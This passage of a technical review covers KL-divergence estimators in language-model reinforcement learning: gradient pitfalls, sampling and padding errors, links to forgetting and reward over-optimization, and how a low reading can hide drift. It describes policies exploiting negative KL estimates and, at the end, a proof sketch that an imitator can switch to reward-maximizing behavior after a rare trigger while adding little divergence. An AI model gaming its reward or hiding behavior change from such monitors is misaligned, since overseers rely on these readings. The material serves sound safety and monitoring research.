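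Many programs therefore keep only the most probable tokens, and the estimate depends on how they treat the rest. In *KDRL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with a penalty for diverging from a larger teacher model. When they kept only the teacher's top tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, the reward dropped early. They suspect that tokens outside the top set were penalized too heavily. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) computes the top tokens' contribution exactly and samples one token from the remainder, weighted so that the estimate is right on average. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies versions that merge tokens into groups. Merging can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so a monitor built this way may miss drift among rare tokens.

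### Accurate readings and wrong gradients

A formula that measures the divergence well can still fail as a training penalty. Training libraries either subtract the divergence estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss, which the optimizer differentiates and tries to reduce.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why the choice matters. The divergence is an average of some estimate $k$ over the policy's own samples, so changing the parameters changes it in two ways. It changes the value of $k$ for each response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. For an unbiased $k$, the correct gradient has a term for each:

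$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Automatic differentiation of the loss treats the sampled text as fixed, so it computes only the left-hand term, while putting the estimate in the reward produces only the right-hand term.

For k1, the left-hand term averages to zero. The derivative of k1 is $\nabla\log\pi$, and because probabilities always sum to one, increases for some responses offset decreases for others. Using k1 in the loss therefore adds noise to training without restraining the policy. The right-hand term alone is the correct gradient, so k1 works in the reward.

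When k3 is used in the loss, as in the published form of GRPO, the gradient comes entirely from the $r-1$ term that Schulman added to reduce noise. At a single token, this is the gradient of forward KL instead of reverse KL. Tang and Munos call this a bug and note that multiplying the added term by any factor would change the strength of the penalty without changing the average KL estimate. Although k2 is a biased estimator, it gives the correct single-token gradient when used in the loss.

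In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The table pairs their results with the two-token example. The middle columns give the slope of the penalty as the probability of A rises. A positive slope means training pushes the policy back toward the reference model.

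| Penalty | Slope at 0.55/0.45 | Slope at 0.9/0.1 | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.201 | 2.20 | not applicable |
| k1 in the reward | 0.201 | 2.20 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.001 | −2.25 | collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | 0.202 | 4.44 | stable |

The negative slopes for k3 in the reward mean that the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model. When the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, the penalty is 2.39 for B and only 0.14 for A, so the policy learns to avoid B, which it already writes too rarely. Every run with k3 in the reward collapsed at least partly. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to large bias and variance. Their derivation also shows the push away from the reference, since the error term in the gradient is the token-level forward KL with its sign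 reversed.

With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every coefficient except 0.1, and Qwen became unstable at some coefficients. The stable runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as expected from the zero average.

Both remaining configurations trained stably, but k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more in mathematics, at 16 percent, than in the sciences, at 4 percent. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and forward KL during training but could not explain the difference from them. The penalty did not always help. Larger coefficients lowered scores, and training without any penalty worked best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code.

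Experiments by Tang and Munos suggest that the wrong gradient matters most after large drift. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a coefficient of 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. The two-token slopes are also close, at 0.202 and 0.201, for the policy that has barely moved. They also trained the same kind of model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct single-token gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

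A gradient that is correct for each token still misses part of the gradient for the whole response, because changing one token changes the prefixes of all later tokens. To account for this, Tang and Munos multiply each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. In the imitation test, gradients for the whole response worked better than any token-by-token version.

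Other experiments only partly support putting k1 in the reward. Xu and colleagues found that adding the teacher's log-ratios to the reward made training collapse early, whereas k2 in the loss worked well and beat k3 by 1.4 percent on a competition mathematics test. They used a separate teacher and responses of up to about 20,000 tokens, though, and the sum of log-ratios over that many tokens may have outweighed the reward for a correct answer. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested the three formulas on diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Because these models give no token-by-token probabilities, each formula had to be applied to a whole response. On Sudoku puzzles, training stopped improving at a low reward with k3, fluctuated and then collapsed with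 k1, and was stable with k2. k3 failed because it contains an exponential, which turns a log-ratio of 20 nats into a factor of nearly 500 million.

Someone monitoring a run can miss a penalty that isn't working, because the log records the value of the estimate and not its gradient. With k1 in the loss, the log can show an accurate divergence rising steadily while the penalty does nothing to restrain it.

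### Negative readings

Some negative k1 averages are due to sampling noise alone. With the policy at 0.55/0.45, the average over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01, twice the divergence itself, and is negative about 30 percent of the time. The average over 10,000 tokens is almost never negative.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* notes that replacing negative per-token values with zero makes the estimate biased. In the example, it raises the average from 0.005 to 0.052, about ten times the true divergence.

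A k1 average that stays negative over large batches points to a fault, usually that the text did not come from the distribution whose probabilities the program recorded. If the tokens really come from a distribution $\mu$, the average is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

k1 is negative whenever $\mu$ is closer to the reference model than to the policy, as measured by these two divergences. If the reference model generated all the text, k1 would equal minus the forward KL.

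Sampling settings are a common cause. Many programs sample at a temperature below 1, which makes probable tokens even more probable, but record the original probabilities. If the policy's probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for the alternative, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces A 98.8 percent of the time. The k1 estimate then averages 0.56 nats, while the policy's true divergence is 0.37 and that of the sharpened distribution, from which the text was sampled, is 0.63.

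Top-k sampling, which samples only from the $k$ most probable tokens, can make every k1 estimate negative. Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, while the policy gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The true divergence is 0.02 nats. If the program always takes the top token ($k = 1$), the k1 estimate is always log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22.

The *Training FAQ* for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, warns that a policy can exploit negative divergence estimates. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so a negative estimate becomes a bonus, and driving it down may be easier than learning the task. The FAQ also warns about minimum-length settings, which block the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If the policy moves probability onto the blocked token, the recorded probability of every token it can write falls, which lowers the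 estimate. The recommended settings turn off the minimum length, top-k sampling and the related nucleus sampling.

k3 hides such faults because it can't go negative. In the top-k example it reads 0.027, a believable figure close to the true divergence. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page, states that on tokens from any other source the formula estimates neither direction of KL. It is therefore worth logging k1 as well, if only as a check on the sampling.

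### Old rollouts and mismatched software

Text can also come from the wrong distribution because an older version of the policy generated it. To save time, many programs make several updates with one large batch of rollouts, or keep generating rollouts while training continues. By the time the program computes the divergence, the policy has changed.

The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution to the estimate by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. Amini and colleagues show how to combine this correction with their estimator. For long responses, the ratio can become very large, so a few responses can dominate the estimate. For example, a ratio of 1.01 at each of 500 tokens multiplies out to about 145. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes a correction to k3 that uses a separate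 ratio for each token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if only the next token is corrected, the prefixes still come from the other distribution.

Shah and colleagues also note that none of their four configurations has an unbiased gradient when the rollouts are old, but the practical ranking stayed the same. They tested three degrees of delay between generation and training with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on an arithmetic puzzle. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty.

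Fresh rollouts can be mismatched too, because most training systems generate text with an inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron. The two engines load the same parameters but give slightly different probabilities. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces the differences to numerical precision, the low-level arithmetic routines, and the order in which those routines add numbers, which affects rounding. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two kinds of engine on identical Qwen3-8B parameters and found positions where their most probable tokens differed.

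If the program takes the policy's log-probabilities from the inference engine and the reference model's from the training engine, differences between the engines can look like drift. An error averaging 0.0005 nats per token would add 5 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens. Computing k1 before the first update can reveal such errors. The policy and the reference model are identical at that point, so k1 should be zero at every token when the same software scores both, and any other value measures the error in the system.

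Scoring both models with the training engine removes most of the mismatch's effect on the measured divergence, but not its effect on training, because the inference engine still samples text from slightly different probabilities. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes two harms: the gradient is biased, and training tunes the parameters for one engine when users will run the model on another. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) gave the two engines matching arithmetic routines. In training on school mathematics, the divergence between the engines was then exactly zero, whereas it had stayed above zero throughout with the usual 16-bit number format, BF16. Rewards were also consistently higher with the matching routines.

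### Padding and length

Padding can make the average divergence per token wrong even when the log-probabilities are correct. Programs process responses in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The calculation has to exclude these tokens. If a program divides the total for a 100-token response by a padded length of 400, the per-token divergence comes out at a quarter of its true value.

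Skipping too many tokens causes a different error. The settings in Hugging Face's FAQ use the end-of-text token as padding. A program that ignores every copy of that token also drops the real one at the end of the response, so the divergence estimate leaves out part of any change in when the policy ends its responses.

Programs also average over tokens and responses in different ways. Suppose one response has 100 tokens, another has 900, and the log-ratios in each add up to 10 nats. The average per response is 10 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 20/1,000, or 0.02 nats per token, while averaging the two per-token figures gives 0.056. Any of these numbers could appear in a log as "KL". Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* adds up the tokens in each response, whereas Xu and colleagues pool all the tokens in a batch. If training changes the length of responses, a per-token average can fall while the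 divergence of whole responses rises.

### Drift from the sampling policy

Training logs often contain a second KL figure, which compares the current policy with the recent version that generated the rollouts. Hugging Face calls it `policy/approxkl_avg` in TRL and warns that it is not the same as `objective/kl`, the divergence from the reference model. This figure shows whether individual updates are too large or the rollouts too old, but it does not measure how far the policy has moved since the start of training.

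Small updates can add up quickly, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. If 100 updates each move the policy 0.001 nats from its predecessor, all in the same direction, the policy ends up about 100² × 0.001, or 10 nats, from the reference model. The divergence between successive policies would stay at 0.001 nats throughout.

The sampled estimate can also rise when the policy has hardly changed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* deliberately takes the older policy's probabilities from the inference engine, so its estimate includes the effects of both old rollouts and numerical mismatch between the inference and training software. The training program leaves responses with a large divergence and a poor reward out of the update. This is a sensible filter for unreliable data, but a sudden rise in the estimate could come from a software change as easily as from learning.

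## What a high divergence reading means

A reading of 20 nats shows that the policy writes differently from the reference model, but not whether it has lost old skills or begun to exploit its reward. Researchers have tested the link between divergence and both harms. The evidence for a link to forgetting is much stronger in comparisons between training methods than in comparisons between reinforcement-learning runs.

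### Forgetting and forward KL

The best-known evidence comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many models with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and the coding test HumanEval. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task with little change in the benchmark scores, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with large drops in those scores.

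Forgetting tracked the forward KL measured on prompts from the new task, so monitoring for it doesn't require knowing in advance which old skills are at risk. A quadratic curve fitted to the language-model runs accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

Language models are expensive to train hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy version called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 2 is a correct answer to a picture of an 8. Many different output distributions are therefore equally accurate, as they are for a language model. The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, which involves recognizing items of clothing. It then trained on parity alone, and the researchers measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. With about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints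 from the middle of training, the fit to forward KL reached an R² of 0.96. They compared other predictors in the same way:

| Predictor of forgetting in ParityMNIST | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance (L2) measure of output change | 0.56 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

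These figures all come from the toy example, so they don't establish which signal works best for a language model. They do suggest that reverse KL, which training logs usually include, works almost as well as forward KL.

A correlation could arise from some other difference between the training methods, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the divergence directly. For each image, they calculated the fully accurate answer distribution closest to the pretrained network's and drew labels from it for supervised fine-tuning. The network trained on those labels forgot less than the networks trained with reinforcement learning. In this toy experiment, at least, a small divergence protected performance on the old task whichever training method produced it.

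"RL's Razor" attributes the low divergence of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own samples. In its chemistry test, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. A method that trained on other models' answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning, even though it also used incorrect answers as negative examples.

For someone monitoring a reinforcement-learning run, the main weakness of the 0.71 figure is that it pools supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs. Most of the forgetting occurred in the supervised runs, with little in the reinforcement-learning runs. A curve can separate the two methods well and still rank runs of a single method poorly. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they have no mechanism to explain why divergence on a new task should damage performance on old ones, and do not know whether the relationship holds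 for the largest models.

### Replications and challenges

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship in a similar comparison. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then measured the average performance loss on other tasks. Across 18 runs, forward KL had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit). The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with KL in nats and the loss in percentage points.

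| Training task | Fine-tuning on its own correct answers | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | KL 52.4, loss 6.9 | KL 61.1, loss 26.2 | KL 2.6, loss 1.6 |
| MMLU | KL 39.3, loss 34.6 | KL 48.4, loss 28.9 | KL 4.1, loss 0.3 |
| Countdown | KL 796.7, loss 25.3 | KL 1,254.7, loss 24.2 | KL 70.6, loss −0.6 |

Within each row, GRPO has both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, as *RL's Razor* would predict. Across rows, though, divergence is a poor guide to loss. GRPO on Countdown moved the model 70.6 nats with no loss, while fine-tuning the model on its own MMLU answers moved it 39.3 nats and lost 34.6 points. An alarm set at 50 nats would have flagged the GRPO run and missed the fine-tuning run that did the damage.

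The positive relationship between divergence and forgetting disappears in the six GRPO runs alone, three with Llama and three with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their correlation is −0.65, so runs with higher divergence tended to show slightly less forgetting. Six runs with losses of under two points cannot establish a negative relationship, but they don't support a positive one.

Two studies of other training methods also found an unreliable link. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned models on documents. On invented news articles, correlations between per-token KL and forgetting ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation is based on only six models.

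Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to match a frozen copy of the same model that had been given extra help, such as a worked solution. Higher reverse KL was associated with slightly worse scores on old tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.19 for KL per token and −0.48 for KL per response. Scores on the old tasks changed by at most 3 points on average, so there was little change for KL to predict.

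In the same study, KL per token and KL per response ranked the 27 models almost independently, with a rank correlation of −0.15, so the choice of average matters. One group of models trained on logic puzzles had the highest KL per token, 4.10 nats, but its responses were only five tokens long and totaled about 20 nats each. A mathematics model averaged 0.09 nats per token, but its responses were about 550 tokens long and totaled 40 nats each.

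Despite this mixed record, some later theoretical work assumes the relationship holds. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for instance, uses an assumed law relating KL divergence to forgetting to derive how much extra forgetting a poorly matched teacher causes.

### Divergence on the wrong prompts

A low divergence on the new task can coincide with a large change on an old one. *RL Forgets!* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that KL on new-task prompts is a good proxy for forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. The researchers trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, and the models forgot substantially under ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-VL-4B, trained with GSPO, averaged 70.1 percent accuracy on each task just after training on it, but 55.9 percent across the tasks at the end of the sequence.

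Luo and colleagues then measured KL on prompts from the earlier tasks, using text generated by the policy saved after each task. Their method, which discourages changes to parameters that moved a lot in earlier training, kept this KL much lower than GSPO did and finished at 67.3 percent. A GRPO penalty computed on current-task prompts reduced learning without reliably improving final accuracy across model sizes.

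The average score can also hide the damage that a monitor is supposed to predict. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained Qwen3-VL models on one task at a time. In the worst case, GRPO lowered the score on an unrelated benchmark, which tests counting objects in images, by 67 percent of its starting value. Other benchmarks improved in the same runs, so the average stayed roughly flat. A study that correlates KL with average scores could miss this kind of loss. Kumar and colleagues found much less forgetting in four text-only models.

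They also tried keeping the model's predictions stable on inputs unrelated to any task, by penalizing changes in its predictions on 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens. In each of nine combinations of model size and training task, the largest drop on any benchmark was between 0.1 and 9.1 percent. Every other method they tested on the full set, including GRPO with a KL penalty, dropped at least 36 percent in at least one case. They used the random text for training rather than monitoring, but the result is a good reason to measure divergence on some fixed text as well as on rollouts.

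### What a small KL guarantees

Mathematics gives a firm guarantee in one case. Suppose an evaluation scores each response between 0 and 1, and let $s$ be a model's average score. A change of policy cannot move this average by more than the total variation between the two models' responses. Pinsker's inequality then bounds total variation by KL:

$$|s(\pi)-s(\pi_{\text{ref}})|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

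Either direction of KL can be used to bound total variation, because total variation is symmetric. The KL has to cover whole responses to the evaluation prompts, so a KL measured on mathematics rollouts gives no guarantee about results on a history test.

With a KL of 0.02 nats on the evaluation prompts, the score can change by at most 10 points out of 100. The limit rises to 50 points at 0.5 nats and to the full 100 points at 2 nats, so the bound is uninformative from 2 nats upward. In a 500-token response, an average of 0.004 nats per token adds up to 2 nats. Luo and colleagues prove a version of the bound for token-level KL. It multiplies the average by the response length, so the guarantee is weaker for long responses.

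No bound can be much tighter than Pinsker's, because a small KL can accompany a large drop in score. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, and the policy never gives a correct answer but keeps the relative frequencies of the wrong ones. The score falls by 80 points. The reverse KL is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats, and Pinsker's bound on the change at that KL is 90 points.

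Reverse KL is the same whether the dropped responses were good or bad, so a policy that gained 80 points by dropping only wrong answers would also show 1.61 nats.

### True reward as divergence grows

For reward over-optimization, the classic evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many runs, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized policies against the proxies and then scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward first rose with divergence and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, they fitted these curves:

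$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ by method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at a KL of $e^{2(\alpha/\beta-1)}$. The gain falls to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times that KL.

The location of the peak is extremely sensitive to the constants. The gold reward peaks at 20 nats if $\alpha/\beta$ is 2.5, but at 148 nats if it is 3.5. A safe divergence for one reward model may therefore be far too high or needlessly low for another. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning took more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimize the reward model. In their experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given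 KL.

Later work has confirmed the general shape in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

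Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root and add the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. In their model, the true rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy has a divergence of $K$ nats, a standard inequality limits its average gain $\Delta$ for every positive $t$:

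$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Doubling the possible gain therefore takes four times the divergence.

The data impose a separate limit. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about any others. If a fraction $f$ of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best choose the highest reward among about $2fM$ candidates. Together, the two limits give:

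$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2fM)\}}$$

Once the divergence $K$ passes a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further divergence cannot improve the guaranteed ceiling on true reward and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. With 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand relevant to each prompt, the limit is 6.4 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only 0.69 nats.

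Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it fitted the results with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99. Its constants depend on idealized assumptions about prompts and responses, so the formula is more useful for deciding how a threshold should change with the data than for setting its value.

All these curves describe quality as judged by a learned model, so they do not show when to stop a run that uses an answer checker. A correct final answer stays correct however far the policy has moved.

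### High readings from ordinary text

Successful training often requires a large divergence. Filtering the reference model's responses to keep only the correct ones gives a reverse KL of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that is always correct can have a lower reverse KL. For a problem that the reference model solves one time in a hundred, the minimum is 4.6 nats. A policy can reach this minimum by sharpening, which shifts probability onto correct responses the reference model already gives, without producing any new text.

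The same reasoning works for partial success. If the policy's success rate is $a$, its reverse KL splits exactly into three terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\Big[a\log\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}\Big]+a\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wrong}}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{correct}}$ compares the two models' distributions over correct responses only, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wrong}}$ does the same for wrong ones. *Denser ≠ Better* uses this split for forward KL. The bracketed term is the divergence that the change in accuracy requires, and sampling both models several times on the same prompt gives an estimate of it.

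If accuracy on a prompt rises from 30 to 70 percent, that change accounts for 0.34 nats of divergence. If the logged divergence is 12 nats, the other 11.66 come from changes in how the policy writes its right and wrong answers. Those changes might be harmless, but the higher accuracy does not explain them.

Answer formats are a common source of the remainder. Suppose a checker accepts only boxed answers, and the reference model boxes its answer in one response out of 50. A policy that always does so adds ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to the divergence, even if the mathematics is unchanged. Boxed answers are still in distribution for a model trained on many mathematics papers.

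Learning when to stop also raises the divergence. A pretrained model may answer a question and then keep writing, as Llama 3.1 405B did with its gambling-law deadline. If the reference model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.05 after the answer and the policy gives it 0.99, that position adds 2.9 nats. With the box and the rise in accuracy, the total is about 7 nats, even though the policy has not written anything strange.

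A high reading is more worrying when these explanations don't account for it. Splitting KL into excess surprisal and lost entropy helps identify sharpening, but a new format also raises surprisal, because the reference model rarely chose it. To rule out a new format, someone has to read the responses or find where in them the divergence occurs.

### Training without a KL penalty

A KL penalty can slow learning because useful changes also raise KL. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the penalty coefficient is 0.05, and the penalty uses KL summed over the response. A change that turns certain failure into certain success then improves the total reward only if it adds less than 20 nats. A policy that writes a 10,000-token chain of thought with an average KL of 0.01 nats per token accumulates 100 nats.

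DAPO, one of the two recipes in the Qwen experiments, omits the penalty because its developers expected a model learning long reasoning to move far from its starting point. Luo and colleagues say that GSPO's developers also removed it to improve learning. The original reason for the penalty is also weaker here, since an answer checker does not become unreliable on unusual text the way a reward model does. Dropping the penalty also saves time. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, GRPO took 37 percent longer per step with a penalty than without one.

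The evidence that the penalty prevents forgetting is mixed. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and with no penalty, and found similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting except for Llama models trained on instruction following. In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning without a penalty caused little forgetting. Kumar and colleagues trained vision-language models using GRPO with a penalty, and found that performance on a benchmark could still fall by 36 percent for Qwen3-VL and 53 percent for Gemma 4 E2B.

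The direction of the KL penalty may matter more than whether one is used. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on mathematics and then on general chat. With the mathematics score just before the chat stage set to 100, one model scored 73 after chat training with a forward penalty and 26 with a reverse penalty. In another comparison the scores were nearly equal, at 71 and 68. Forward KL heavily penalizes the policy for no longer giving certain responses, which would explain better retention, but it can also hold back learning on the new task.

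When training includes a divergence penalty, it pushes the divergence estimate down, so a low reading partly reflects the size of the penalty coefficient and may reflect a flaw in the estimator. Without the penalty, the reading is a better measure of how far training has moved the model. But it will usually be higher, so a threshold taken from penalized runs could trigger alarms throughout a healthy unpenalized run.

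A training program without a divergence penalty may also never load the reference model, in which case there is no divergence reading. The developer can get one by saving the starting checkpoint and using it to score a few hundred rollouts at regular intervals. This takes little compute and doesn't affect training.

### Resetting the reference model

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA recipe for long reinforcement-learning runs, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. NVIDIA found that the penalty can come to dominate the objective during a long run and stall learning. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, so the policy can move further.

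Each reset also returns the reading to zero, although the policy has not moved back. The reading then measures only the change since that reset, and adding up the readings from each stage does not give the total change. Suppose the original model uses some phrase in 0.1 percent of its responses. Training raises this to 3 percent, then 50 percent, then 97 percent, with a reset after each of the first two stages, and nothing else changes.

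| Point in the run | Use of the phrase | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 1 | 3% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| End of stage 2 | 50% | 1.08 | 2.76 |
| End of stage 3 | 97% | 0.56 | 6.57 |

The readings from the three stages add up to 1.71 nats, about a quarter of the true divergence. The last reading is also lower than the one before it, although the policy has moved further from the original model. Anyone who resets the reference model for training should therefore keep the original for measurement and log the divergence from both.

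A divergence reading also depends on which model it is measured against. Many runs start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning or earlier reinforcement learning. If divergence is measured from that model, it is zero at the start of the run, even though the policy may already be some way from the pretrained model.

### Locating the change within a response

The chain rule splits the divergence into one term per token position, so a monitor can plot KL token by token. Suppose two runs both show 12 nats over 400-token responses. In one, 4 nats come from the first few tokens, 3 from the end-of-text token, and the other 5 from a handful of words in between. In the other, every position contributes 0.03 nats. The first pattern suggests that the model has changed how it opens responses and when it stops, while the second indicates that its predictions have changed slightly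 at every position.

*Sparse but Critical* plotted Jensen-Shannon divergence by position in the response for the two RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. On average, the divergence was highest near the beginning, fell through the middle and rose modestly toward the end. The Qwen team links the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem and the late rise to answer formatting and stopping. But individual responses varied widely, and large changes could occur anywhere.

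Supervised fine-tuning of the same model raised divergence across the whole response, whereas RLVR typically makes only a few isolated changes. A reinforcement-learning run that starts to show the broader pattern deserves attention. This is an inference from one set of comparisons, and no published threshold separates the two patterns.

The reference model's certainty at a high-divergence position is more informative than the token alone. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at these positions, yet most of its occurrences had low divergence. If the reference model split its probability between "First" and "Let", a shift toward one of them is ordinary sharpening. If it gave one token a probability of 0.99 and the policy now picks another, the new token had a probability of at most 0.01 under the reference model, and the policy continues from a prefix that the reference model would rarely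 have produced.

The conservatively trained version changed mainly where the original model had been uncertain. The DAPO version, trained without a penalty, also replaced predictions the original model had been confident in. The plot cannot show whether those replacements were improvements, but it lets a person read a few places instead of the whole response.

These plots need the exact KL over the whole vocabulary because log-ratios are noisy. Averaging them over responses does little to reduce the noise when the important change falls at a different position in each response. A program can compute the exact values for a small sample of rollouts and highlight the tokens with the highest values in the text.

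## How a low divergence reading can hide real drift

A policy's behavior can get much worse while its divergence from the reference model stays low. This is more dangerous than the opposite error, in which a harmless change, such as a new answer format, raises the divergence. Divergence may stay low because the reference model is itself wrong about unfamiliar text, or because averaging dilutes one large change. A very rare response may also receive an enormous reward, and small changes to many actions may add up to a very different situation.

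### A reference model that rules out too little

Developers usually want the policy to stay close to acceptable human behavior, and they use the reference model as a proxy for that behavior. Pretraining on human text makes KL(humans‖reference) small, and the training penalty keeps KL(policy‖reference) small. But KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so these two small values do not limit KL(policy‖humans), even with a stricter threshold on KL(policy‖reference).

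The main theorem that Cohen and colleagues prove concerns how much bad behavior a very good imitator has to leave open. It uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that might be producing the demonstrator's actions. A program of $n$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predict the observed actions well gain weight, and the method predicts from the weighted mixture. The proof has five steps:

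1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator so far. Write a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, and afterwards chooses actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The variant needs extra code to recognize the event, compute the reward and search for good actions. If this takes $\Delta$ bits, the variant's starting weight is $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
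3. Since the event has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, and past data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a variant, so at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight is on reward-maximizing behavior after the event.
5. A policy that switches to this behavior when the event occurs therefore adds at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats to the divergence, however long it continues.

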